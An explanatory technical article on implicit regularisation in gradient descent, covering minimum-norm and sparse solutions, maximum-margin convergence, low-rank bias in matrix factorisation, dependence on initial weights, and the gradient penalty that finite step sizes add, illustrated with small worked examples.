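# Implicit regularisation of gradient descent, and why it is not a property of gradient descent alone

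## What is implicit regularisation?

Implicit regularisation, also called implicit bias, is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure rather than from any term in the training objective. It is studied mainly in neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Networks often have far more parameters than there are examples (they are overparameterised), in which case a great many settings of the parameters match the examples perfectly. These settings all score equally well on the objective but give different answers on new inputs. Yet training consistently ends at settings that do well on new inputs.

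Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it, such as (1, 1), (2, 0) or (100, −98). On the new input (1, 0), these three pairs predict 1, 2 and 100. The training data don't favour any of these pairs, so the choice between them must depend on something else.

Real networks have the same freedom. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1,649,402 parameters, on CIFAR-10. This standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes has 50,000 training images. Without the usual safeguards against overfitting, the network labelled every training image correctly and got 85.75% of the test images right. They then replaced the training labels with random ones. The network fitted all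 of those too, but scored 9.78% on the test images, no better than guessing. A network that can fit random labels could presumably also fit the true labels in a way that fails on new images.

Such useless fits exist. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained another image classifier, ResNet-18, on the correct CIFAR-10 labels from two kinds of starting point. Starting from random weights, as is usual, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 84.8% on the test images. Starting from weights already trained on random labels, it again reached 100% on the training images but only 56.0% on the test images.

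Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, had already suggested why. A network with 32 hidden units could fit every training example in a dataset of handwritten digits, and its test error kept falling as they added more units, although the standard account predicted that it would rise. They wrote that most of the perfect fits available to a large network "would horribly overfit", so the optimisation had to be favouring the better ones. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe this as breaking a tie. Anyone who fits a model by minimising its error has to choose which functions to consider and needs a rule, stated or not, for choosing among those that fit equally well. In deep learning, the training algorithm supplies that rule.

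### Loss, gradient and step

Let θ stand for all the parameters together and ℓᵢ(θ) for the error on the i-th of N training examples. The training loss is the average error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, which makes the squared error zero. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, only approaches zero as the outputs grow without limit, so a classifier is usually said to interpolate when it predicts every training label correctly. Test error is the error on examples not used in training. It estimates the true risk, which is the expected error on new examples from the same source. A model generalises well when its good performance on the training set carries over to such examples.

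The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way, again and again:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − h∇L(θₜ)

The number h is the learning rate, or step size. When every update uses all N examples, as here, the method is full-batch gradient descent. If h shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, the jumps merge into a continuous curve, gradient flow:

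dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Gradient flow is an idealisation of gradient descent. Many theorems are about gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse than the discrete steps of gradient descent (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*).

Full-batch gradient descent is itself rare in practice. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, remark that people almost never train neural networks with it, although it is the conceptual basis of the methods they do use. The simplest of those is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which splits the training set into m = N/B batches of B examples each and makes one update per batch:

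θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − h∇Lₖ(θₜ)

Here Lₖ is the average error on batch k. One pass through all m batches is an epoch. In this version each example comes up exactly once per epoch, which is the usual practice and what Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) assume in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. In much other theory, each batch is a fresh random sample from the whole training set, so some examples come up twice in an epoch and others not at all. This difference changes how much randomness remains at the end of an epoch.

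### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Explicit regularisation adds a term to the loss. A common choice penalises large parameters:

L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Anyone can read the preference off the formula. With implicit regularisation there is only L, and the preference has to be inferred from where training goes.

The idea can be made exact by finding the penalty that would have had the same effect. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for a function R such that minimising L + R gives the same result as running the actual procedure on L alone. Vardi uses a narrower definition for regression, in which training arrives at a setting with the smallest R among all those with zero loss. A penalty of the first kind can pull training away from a perfect fit,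 as stopping early does, while one of the second kind only decides between perfect fits. Neither definition guarantees that a usable R exists for a given network, and Rudoler and colleagues observe that rigorous analysis is still mostly confined to simple cases.

Even after showing that training prefers certain solutions, we need a further argument to explain why those solutions perform well on new data. People tend to describe them as simple, and Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this description is being used in place of a theorem. Classical learning theory proves that when a whole class of models has limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels, training error is a reliable guide to true risk for every model in the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for a single model with small weights or a short description. Vardi is more hopeful about linear regression,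 where standard bounds for predictors with small weights can account for generalisation. Those bounds apply to the class of all predictors below a given size, though, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that noisy labels limit what any bound on the gap between training error and true risk can show. If even the best possible model gets a fraction q of new labels wrong, a model that fits every training label has zero training error and a true risk of at least q, so the gap cannot fall below q however many examples there are.

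### Flat and sharp minima

Many accounts of implicit regularisation describe the favoured solutions by the shape of the loss around them. The Hessian, ∇²L(θ), is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the loss curves in each direction. Its largest eigenvalue is the sharpness:

S(θ) = λₘₐₓ(∇²L(θ))

Near a minimum, a small move of length ε in the most curved direction raises the loss by about Sε²/2, where S is the sharpness, so a minimum with low sharpness is flat. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) had earlier defined a flat minimum more loosely, as a large connected region of parameter space "where the error remains approximately constant", and argued that such regions correspond to simple networks that overfit little.

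Sharpness depends on both the function and the parametrisation, which is how the parameters are turned into that function. For example, *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) uses a test model that predicts abx from an input x, with two parameters a and b. Given one training example with input 1 and target 1, and the loss ½(1 − ab)², every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly and has sharpness a² + b². The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and just over 100 at (10, 0.1), although both pairs compute the same function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh and colleagues, 2017) makes the corresponding argument for deep networks, whose internal symmetries also allow parameters to be rescaled without changing the function.

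It is therefore unclear whether flat minima do better on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) linked small batches to flat minima and flat minima to good generalisation. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) relied mainly on measures designed to be robust to such rescaling. They found that explicitly regularised networks often reached sharper minima than unregularised ones while generalising better. Cohen and colleagues study how sharpness affects the stability of training and do not claim that it bears on generalisation. Here, "flat" describes only the loss surface.

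### Three effects under one name

The phrase "the bias of gradient descent" conflates three things. We can separate them by comparing three ways of training the same model from the same starting point: gradient flow, full-batch gradient descent with learning rate h, and SGD with the same h and batches of B examples.

Gradient flow reaches one particular minimum out of the many, and this is the bias of the path. It exists even with infinitely small steps and no batches. The bias depends on the starting point and the parametrisation as well as the algorithm, as the model with two weights shows. There the gradient always points along the direction (1, 1), so both weights change by equal amounts. A start at (0, 0) leads to (1, 1), and a start at (3, 1) leads to (2, 0). Suppose instead that the weights are written as squares, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and training adjusts u₁ and u₂. The flow then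 keeps the ratio of the two weights fixed, so the start at (3, 1) leads to (1.5, 0.5). The data, the loss and the algorithm are the same in all three cases, but the predictions for the input (1, 0) are 1, 2 and 1.5 respectively. Sutherland (2023) similarly warns in the lecture notes *Implicit Regularization* that, in kernel methods, running gradient descent on a different set of coefficients can produce a different solution.

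Full-batch gradient descent can end at a different point from gradient flow because its steps have finite size. Each update moves in a straight line along the gradient at its starting point, while the flow follows the gradient as it changes. After one step of size h, the two are a distance of order h² apart. In both versions of the two-weight model, the flow runs along a straight line, so finite steps don't change the endpoint, provided they are short enough to converge. In the model abx, the flow follows a curve on which a² − b² stays constant. One discrete step multiplies that quantity by 1 − h²r², where r = 1 − ab is the remaining error, so gradient descent drifts off the curve and reaches a different perfect fit. Barrett and Dherin describe this drift in general, to leading order in h, as an added penalty on the size of the gradient.

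SGD adds a third difference, the effect of the batches, which separates it from full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate h. Each batch gradient differs from the gradient on the whole training set, but these discrepancies largely cancel over an epoch. If SGD computed all m batch gradients at the same point, they would add up to exactly m times the full gradient, and the epoch would amount to one full-batch step of size mh. The discrepancies don't cancel completely because each update moves the parameters before SGD computes the next gradient. The remainder is again second order in h, and Smith and colleagues find that on average it acts like a penalty on the gradients of the individual batches.

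The batch effect therefore depends on the steps being finite. As the learning rate goes to zero, SGD too follows gradient flow on the full loss, and only the bias of the path is left. This makes the three effects hard to separate in experiments. Raising the learning rate of SGD strengthens both the step-size effect and the batch effect, and changing the network or its starting point alters the path and quite possibly the other two effects as well.

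It can also lead us to credit the wrong cause. When Neyshabur and colleagues replaced SGD with conjugate gradient, an optimisation method they ran on the full training set, they saw almost identical behaviour, which suggests that the randomness of the batches isn't responsible for most of the preference. The question is how much of the preference comes from the update rule itself, and how much from the step size, the batches, the model or the starting point.

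## What does gradient descent prefer when its steps are very small?

Two parameters are enough to work out the bias of the path exactly. Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 2. A perfect fit requires

θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 2

The solutions form a line through (2, 0), (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 1). Write r = 2 − θ₁ − 2θ₂ for the remaining error and ½r² for the loss. Gradient flow is then

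dθ₁/dt = r,  dθ₂/dt = 2r

Whatever the value of r, θ₂ moves twice as fast as θ₁. Gradient descent from (0, 0) can therefore reach only multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (0.4, 0.8).

This is also the solution closest to zero. The line of solutions runs at right angles to (1, 2), so the path meets it at the nearest point. The squares of the two parameters add up to 0.8 there, compared with 1 at (0, 1) and 4 at (2, 0). If gradient descent starts at (1, 0), it reaches a different solution, (1.2, 0.4), which is the one nearest to (1, 0).

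The same holds for every linear model with squared error. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, so training never changes the part of θ at right angles to all the inputs. Sutherland proves that gradient descent converges to the perfect fit nearest its starting point. If it starts from zero, this is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest ‖θ‖. The theorem holds if a perfect fit exists and the learning rate h is constant and below 2/S, where the sharpness S is the same everywhere because the loss is quadratic. In the example S is 5, so any h below 0.4 gives the same endpoint as gradient flow. The result depends on the algorithm, since sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount, would go from zero to (⅔, ⅔).

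### Squaring the parameters

Now write θ₁ = u₁² and θ₂ = u₂², and let training adjust the u's. The model can still represent every solution with non-negative weights, but the flow is different:

du₁/dt = 2r·u₁,  du₂/dt = 4r·u₂

Each u grows in proportion to its own size, as money does at compound interest, and u₂ has twice the growth rate of u₁. Start both at a small value ε. By the time u₁ has grown by a factor g, u₂ has grown by g². So u₂ = u₁²/ε throughout training, which in terms of the weights means

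θ₁ = ε√θ₂

Training ends when θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 2. If ε is tiny, θ₁ is tiny too, so θ₂ must be close to 1. With ε = 0.01 the endpoint is about (0.010, 0.995), and as ε shrinks it approaches (0, 1), which is sparse, meaning that some of its weights are zero. Both models initially predict zero or very nearly zero, but after training the first predicts 0.4 for the new input (1, 0) and the second predicts 0.01.

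Among all the solutions, (0, 1) has the smallest L1 norm, |θ₁| + |θ₂|. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result for squared weights. Suppose gradient flow starts with all weights equal. If its endpoint approaches a limit as the starting weights shrink to zero, and that limit fits the data, then the limit has the smallest L1 norm of any non-negative solution.

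They also point out that the argument needs infinitesimal steps. In the example, one finite step multiplies u₁ by 1 + 2hr and u₂ by 1 + 4hr, which is slightly less than (1 + 2hr)². The parameters therefore drift off the curve u₂ = u₁²/ε, and θ₁ ends up a little larger than it would under the flow.

### How small the start has to be

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out what happens between tiny and large starts. Their model, a diagonal linear network, writes each weight as θᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and starts every u and v at the same value α. It can represent negative weights, and it predicts exactly zero at the start however large α is. If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, they prove, it reaches the one that minimises

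Q(θ) = α² Σᵢ q(θᵢ/α²),  where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

When α is large, the values of z are small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q orders the solutions by their sum of squares. When α is small, q(z) grows roughly like |z| log|z|, and Q orders them by their L1 norm. For θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 2, the formula gives these endpoints:

| Starting value α | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
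| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

When u and v start large, each has to change by only a small fraction to fit the data. Their speeds depend on their sizes and so stay almost in proportion, and the model trains like an ordinary linear one. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. Woodworth and colleagues use "rich" for the opposite limit, where the parameters change a lot relative to their starting size.

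A starting value of 0.01 is small enough here because u₂ grows twice as fast as u₁. If the equation were θ₁ + 1.1θ₂ = 1.1, the solution with the smallest L1 norm would still be (0, 1), but u₂ would grow only 1.1 times as fast as u₁, and the starting value would have to be about 10⁻¹¹ for θ₁ to end at 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues show that some problems require an exponentially small α to get close to the solution with the smallest L1 norm, whereas a moderately large α is enough to get close to the minimum-norm limit. Training from a small starting value is also slow, because the gradient vanishes when all the parameters are zero.

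Depth makes the sparse limit easier to reach, because α no longer has to be exponentially small when each weight is a difference of D-th powers with D at least 3. The limit is the minimum-L1 solution at every depth, whereas the effect of an explicit penalty on the squared parameters would change with D. The flow also does not simply go to the perfect fit nearest its starting point in the space of u and v, as it does in ordinary linear regression. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the function of the weights that choosing the nearest fit would minimise, and it agrees with Q only in the two limits.

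They also show that the sparse preference helps when the true relationship is itself sparse. If it involves only k of d inputs, a number of examples proportional to k log d is enough to generalise well from a very small start, whereas a large start needs a number proportional to d. In experiments with deep nonlinear networks, they found that standard ways of choosing the initial weights put training close to the border between the two regimes.

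### Classification and the maximum margin

The starting point matters less in the long run if the logistic loss replaces the squared error. With the same input (1, 2), suppose the task is now classification, and the model only has to make θ₁ + 2θ₂ positive. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is log(1 + exp(−(θ₁ + 2θ₂))). It never reaches zero, so training keeps moving the parameters along (1, 2). From (1, 0) they follow (1, 0) + s(1, 2), with s growing without limit. The part of the starting point perpendicular to (1, 2) stays fixed, as it did with squared error, but becomes negligible relative to the rest. The predicted class depends only on the direction of θ, which approaches (1, 2) from every starting point.

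With squared parameters, u₂ still grows in proportion to u₁², so the ratio θ₂/θ₁ increases without limit and the direction approaches (0, 1). This happens for a start of any size, as long as both u's are positive. In this example, the eventual direction depends on the parametrisation, not on the start.

With more examples, many directions may classify all of them correctly, in which case the data are linearly separable. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent on a linear model then converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance to the closest training example is as large as possible. An older method, the hard-margin support vector machine, is explicitly designed to find this boundary. The theorem holds from any starting point, provided that the learning rate is below a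 threshold set by the data and the loss. The loss must be smooth and decreasing, with a slope that shrinks exponentially as correct predictions become more confident, as it does for the logistic loss.

The exponential tail explains the result. An example with a lead of z has a weight of about e^(−z) in the gradient. As θ grows, all the leads grow in proportion, and the examples with the smallest leads increasingly dominate the gradient. Eventually θ points along a positive combination of those examples alone, which is the condition the maximum-margin separator satisfies. Losses with heavier tails need not have this effect. Soudry and colleagues report that follow-up work, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), found no convergence to the maximum margin for tails that fall off like a power of z or more slowly.

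The direction of the parameters converges slowly to the maximum-margin direction. After t steps, the parameters are roughly log t times a fixed vector. The training loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/log t. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

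This could explain why further training sometimes helps after a classifier has fitted its data. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, using SGD with momentum. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory predicts this combination, because the direction of the weights improves while their growing size makes the remaining mistakes more confident, which raises the loss. But most of the improvement came before the network had fitted the training set. At epoch 400, with 0.07% of the training images still misclassified, the held-out error was already 9.1%.

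If the limit takes so long to reach, the direction early in training may matter more. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, proves that θ becomes partly aligned with the maximum-margin direction during an early stage. The result covers the exponential and logistic losses, and also discrete steps if they are small enough. For inputs of length at most 1 and a margin of γ, the proof guarantees a cosine between the two directions of about γ in general and about √γ in favourable cases. With a margin of 0.1, even the favourable guarantee allows an angle of about 72 degrees. In Bao's simulations, θ aligns more closely than that, and quickly. The proven time bound is a double exponential that grows as the margin shrinks, so it is of little use for predicting how many steps a particular dataset needs.

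For deep networks the result is weaker. Sutherland describes work by Lyu and Li on homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Under some regularity conditions, small-step training keeps increasing a version of the margin adjusted for the size of the weights. This adjusted margin tends towards something like a local maximum, which may not be the largest possible. *Position* (2026), a paper about research practice in machine learning, notes that Lyu and Li also saw the margin grow in networks trained on images.

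### Low rank, and whether a norm can explain it

Many of these results show that gradient flow converges to the solution that minimises some norm. Researchers hoped to find such a norm for neural networks too, and tested the idea on matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries from the known ones. They wrote the matrix as a product of two or more matrices and trained the entries of those factors, which amounts to training a neural network without nonlinearities.

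In matrix completion, the true matrix is usually assumed to have low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns account for all its entries. Rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which measure the strengths of those patterns. In one experiment, Gunasekar and colleagues used 300 linear measurements of a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2, far too few to determine an arbitrary matrix of that size. Their factorisation could also represent full-rank matrices, but gradient descent with small steps and a start near zero still recovered the true matrix closely.

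They conjectured that such training finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They proved this for training that starts from a multiple of the identity matrix, provided the matrices that define the measurements commute (the order of multiplication doesn't matter). The model with squared parameters is the special case in which all these matrices are diagonal. Measurements of single entries generally don't commute, so the proof doesn't cover ordinary matrix completion. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) then reported experiments in which the conjecture appeared to fail. When few entries were known, gradient descent found matrices with lower rank but a larger nuclear norm than the minimum. With enough known entries, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm is also the one with the lowest rank, so it is hard to tell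 which criterion gradient descent follows.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case where the two criteria pull in opposite directions. Take a 2 × 2 matrix with three known entries, leaving only the top left entry w to fill in:

| | |
|---|---|
| w | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Minimising any norm keeps w within a bounded range, and minimising the nuclear norm gives w = 0. No value of w makes the rank 1, but large values come close. The singular values are both 1 at w = 0 and about 10.1 and 0.1 at w = 10.

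The determinant of this matrix is −1 for any w. But gradient flow on the factors can't change the sign of the product's determinant. If that determinant is positive at the start, w times the bottom right entry must stay larger than the product of the other two entries. As training brings those two towards 1 and the bottom right entry towards 0, w has to grow without limit. Every norm of the matrix then goes to infinity, while the matrix gets closer to rank 1.

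The theorem assumes gradient flow and a balanced start, a condition that links the sizes of neighbouring factors and that small random starts satisfy approximately. The determinant is positive half the time under common random starts. Razin and Cohen prove separately that the loss reaches zero for two factors whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity. Replacing the known 0 with a small nonzero number keeps w finite, but w can still be much larger than the value that minimises any given norm. These results rule out a single norm as the explanation for matrix factorisation in general. They don't contradict the minimum-norm and minimum-L1 theorems, which concern other models.

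Razin and Cohen suggest thinking of the bias as a preference for low rank. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) make this more precise in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, showing that, under certain assumptions, gradient flow on two factors from an infinitesimal initialisation is equivalent to a greedy procedure that raises the rank one step at a time until the matrix fits. They use the equivalence to construct further counterexamples to the nuclear-norm conjecture. With three or more factors, the initialisation doesn't need to be as small, much as Woodworth and colleagues found for sparsity.

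The mechanism is again a difference in growth rates. Suppose we know every entry of a symmetric target matrix whose eigenvalues are positive, and so equal to its singular values. We train two factors on half the squared error, starting each at α times the identity. For each eigenvalue λ of the target, the corresponding eigenvalue of the product reaches half its final size at time ln(λ/α² − 1)/(2λ). With α = 0.01, this time is 4.6 for λ = 1 and 34.5 for λ = 0.1. If the target has only these two eigenvalues, the product is close to rank 1 for much of the time between these two points.

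In this setting the low rank is temporary, because the product eventually matches the whole target. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, give sufficient conditions for a low-rank phase to exist under discrete gradient descent. The conditions concern the gaps between eigenvalues, the size of the initialisation and the learning rate. They also prove that the phase still occurs if the target contains a small error, though its start and end times shift by a bounded amount. Stopping training during the phase therefore gives a low-rank approximation of the true matrix, despite the error in the target.

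### Do deep networks forget their start?

In the two-parameter model, the starting point permanently affects the result with squared error, but its effect eventually disappears with logistic loss. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested how much real networks depend on their starting point. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of the random initial weights, with ten runs at each scale. Using SGD with a low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the network fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every scale. But average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 made almost no difference.

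The dependence largely disappeared under other training procedures. Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, reduced the gap between the best and worst scales to 4.3 percentage points. A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe eliminated the gap and reached 94.2% test accuracy. It used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, explicit regularisation and altered copies of the training images.

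Das and colleagues explain the contrast with the model abx, where gradient flow never changes a² − b² from its initial value. Finite steps, random batches and explicit penalties gradually remove this dependence on the initial weights as their effects accumulate over training. On this view, slow SGD is close enough to gradient flow that its result still depends on where it started. In these experiments, the procedures that erased the influence of the initial scale were also the ones that generalised well from every start. That is a problem for other researchers' argument, based partly on random search over networks, that an untrained network's bias towards simple functions accounts for generalisation.

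Part of the loss in accuracy may come from smaller effective steps rather than from the starting point itself. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and makes the output depend little on the overall size of the weights in most layers. The same update turns a large weight vector through a smaller angle than a small one, so larger initial weights also slow training in relative terms. Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the initial weights, in one family of networks on one dataset, and they present their account of how the memory fades as a way to organise the results, not as a theorem.

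## How do finite steps add a penalty on the gradient?

Numerical analysts knew about the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow long before deep learning, because a gradient descent step is a step of the Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. One of their tools for studying the gap is backward error analysis, which finds a slightly different equation whose exact solution passes closer to the steps. The usual approach instead measures how far the steps stray from the solution of the original equation.

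Barrett and Dherin trace the idea to Wilkinson's 1960 work on numerical linear algebra. To their knowledge, nobody had previously used it to study implicit regularisation in gradient-based optimisers. For gradient descent, the new equation is also gradient flow, but on a different loss.

### From the mismatch to the penalty

Write g for the gradient ∇L(θ) and H for the Hessian ∇²L(θ), both at the point where the step begins. Gradient flow leaves this point with velocity −g. As the parameters move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate +Hg. An object with velocity v and acceleration a travels vt + ½at² in a short time t, and the same formula gives the position of the flow after time h:

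θ(h) = θ − hg + (h²/2)Hg + O(h³)

Here O(h³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as h³. One step of gradient descent ends at θ − hg, so the mismatch is (h²/2)Hg, plus smaller terms.

Smith and colleagues explain the factor of ½ by treating the flow as n gradient steps of size h/n. Each step changes the gradient at every later step, which shifts the final position by (h/n)²Hg for each pair of steps. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total shift approaches (h²/2)Hg as n grows. Gradient descent lacks this term because it takes a single step of size h, with no later steps to affect.

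Now add a small correction c(θ) to the flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) + h·c(θ)

Over a time h, the correction moves the endpoint by h²c, and its other effects are of order h³. To bring the endpoint back to θ − hg, it has to cancel the mismatch:

h²c + (h²/2)Hg = 0, so c = −½Hg

This correction is itself the gradient of something. Differentiating the squared length of the gradient gives ∇‖∇L‖² = 2Hg, so −½Hg equals −¼∇‖∇L‖². The corrected flow is therefore

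dθ/dt = −∇(L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²)

The expression in brackets is the modified loss, and its second term is the gradient penalty. The last step of the derivation depends on starting from a gradient. The Euler method also has a first-order correction for other differential equations, but that correction may not be the gradient of any function, and then there is no penalty. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact version of the same derivation.

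When the loss curves upwards, the gradient shrinks on the way down, so the flow slows before the time h is up. Gradient descent keeps its initial speed and goes further. The flow needs a steeper loss to go as far, which explains the sign of the correction. The gradient of the modified loss is (I + (h/2)H)∇L, where I is the identity matrix. The correction multiplies the gradient's component in a direction with curvature λ by 1 + hλ/2, so it steepens the loss mainly in strongly curved directions.

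After one step from the same point, gradient descent is at a distance of order h² from gradient flow on the original loss and of order h³ from gradient flow on the modified loss. Halving h should therefore divide these local errors by about four and eight, respectively. Following the flow for a fixed time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/h, so the accumulated errors are of order h and h².

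### A check in one dimension

For the loss L = ½Sθ², the gradient is Sθ and one step multiplies θ by 1 − hS. Gradient flow multiplies it by e^(−hS) in the same time. The penalty is (h/4)S²θ², so the modified loss is again a quadratic, but with sharpness S(1 + hS/2) in place of S. The factors are:

| Factor applied to θ | hS = 0.2 | hS = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.8000 | 0.9000 |
| Gradient flow | 0.8187 | 0.9048 |
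| Modified flow | 0.8025 | 0.9003 |

Halving h reduces the error of the original flow from 0.0187 to 0.0048 and that of the modified flow from 0.0025 to 0.0003. These reductions are close to the expected factors of four and eight.

Further corrections reduce the gap again. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, works out the next one. For a quadratic loss, it brings the factor at hS = 0.2 to 0.8004. The complete series of corrections gives the exponent

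−(hS + (hS)²/2 + (hS)³/3 + …) = ln(1 − hS)

and therefore reproduces gradient descent exactly. It converges only when hS is below 1, an early sign that the method has trouble with large steps. For other losses, the later corrections involve third and higher derivatives, and the full series usually diverges. Barrett and Dherin keep only the first correction.

In this example, the penalty speeds up training but can't affect where it ends, because there is only one minimum. The same is true of linear models with squared error, even when they have many solutions. In these models, Hg, like g, is a combination of the training inputs, so the penalty never moves θ at right angles to those inputs. Gradient descent therefore still finds the perfect fit nearest its starting point.

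### How the penalty selects a solution

It does select one in the model abx. With a single training example whose input is 1 and target is y, the loss is ½r², where r = y − ab. Gradient flow obeys

da/dt = rb,  db/dt = ra

Gradient flow conserves a² − b², the imbalance between the two parameters, because its rate of change is 2a·rb − 2b·ra = 0. A discrete step replaces a with a + hrb and b with b + hra. Squaring these and subtracting, the terms in 2hrab cancel, but those in h² do not:

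(a + hrb)² − (b + hra)² = (1 − h²r²)(a² − b²)

This equation is exact for a step of any size. Suppose y = 2 and training starts at a = 2 and b = 0.5 with h = 0.1. Then ab = 1 and r = 1, and the imbalance is 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. One step gives a = 2.05 and b = 0.7, so the new imbalance is 4.2025 − 0.49 = 3.7125, or 99% of the old one.

*Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) explains this geometrically. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so it follows a hyperbola that bends away from the origin. A straight step along the tangent leaves the hyperbola and lands closer to the line a = b.

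The gradient penalty predicts this shrinkage. The squared length of the gradient is r²(a² + b²), so the modified loss is ½r² + (h/4)r²(a² + b²). Its flow for a is

da/dt = (1 + (h/2)(a² + b²))·rb − (h/2)r²·a

and the equation for b is the same with a and b exchanged. The first term is the original flow at a higher speed, which leaves a² − b² unchanged. The second pulls both parameters towards zero in proportion to their size. This is how an explicit penalty on ‖θ‖² would act if its strength were (h/4)r², fading as the fit improves. Together the two equations give

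d(a² − b²)/dt = −hr²(a² − b²)

Over a time h, the imbalance therefore shrinks by a fraction of about h²r², which matches the exact result to leading order. The match is only rough at h = 0.1. The error r falls from 1 to 0.565 in the first step, and the modified flow's pull weakens as r falls, so the flow brings the imbalance down to about 3.727 instead of 3.7125. The flow produces a little over 60% of the true reduction at h = 0.1 and about 96% at h = 0.01.

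Continuing until the model fits gives these endpoints:

| | a | b | a² − b² | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.149 | 0.931 | 3.750 | 5.48 |
| Gradient descent, h = 0.1 | 2.138 | 0.935 | 3.696 | 5.45 |
| Gradient descent, h = 0.3 | 2.069 | 0.967 | 3.346 | 5.22 |
| Flattest solution | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 | 4 |

All four compute the same function, 2x, but differ in sharpness. Since the sharpness at a perfect fit is a² + b² and ab = y there, it can also be written in terms of the imbalance:

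S² = (a² − b²)² + 4y²

The balanced solutions, where a and b are equal in size, are therefore the flattest, and anything that shrinks the imbalance leads to a flatter solution. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves that, when the model is a product of several scalar factors, the solution with equal factors also has the lowest sharpness. According to *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026), Kreisler and colleagues proved that, as gradient descent trains such scalar networks, the sharpness of the solution that gradient flow would reach from the current point falls steadily.

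The effect in the table is small. With h = 0.1, gradient descent covers about 2.5% of the distance in sharpness between the endpoint of the flow and the flattest solution. Beneventano and Woodworth prove that, for a range of learning rates that extends to about 0.34 in this example, the imbalance always ends below its starting value but above zero. Only a step with h|r| exactly 1 would remove the imbalance completely.

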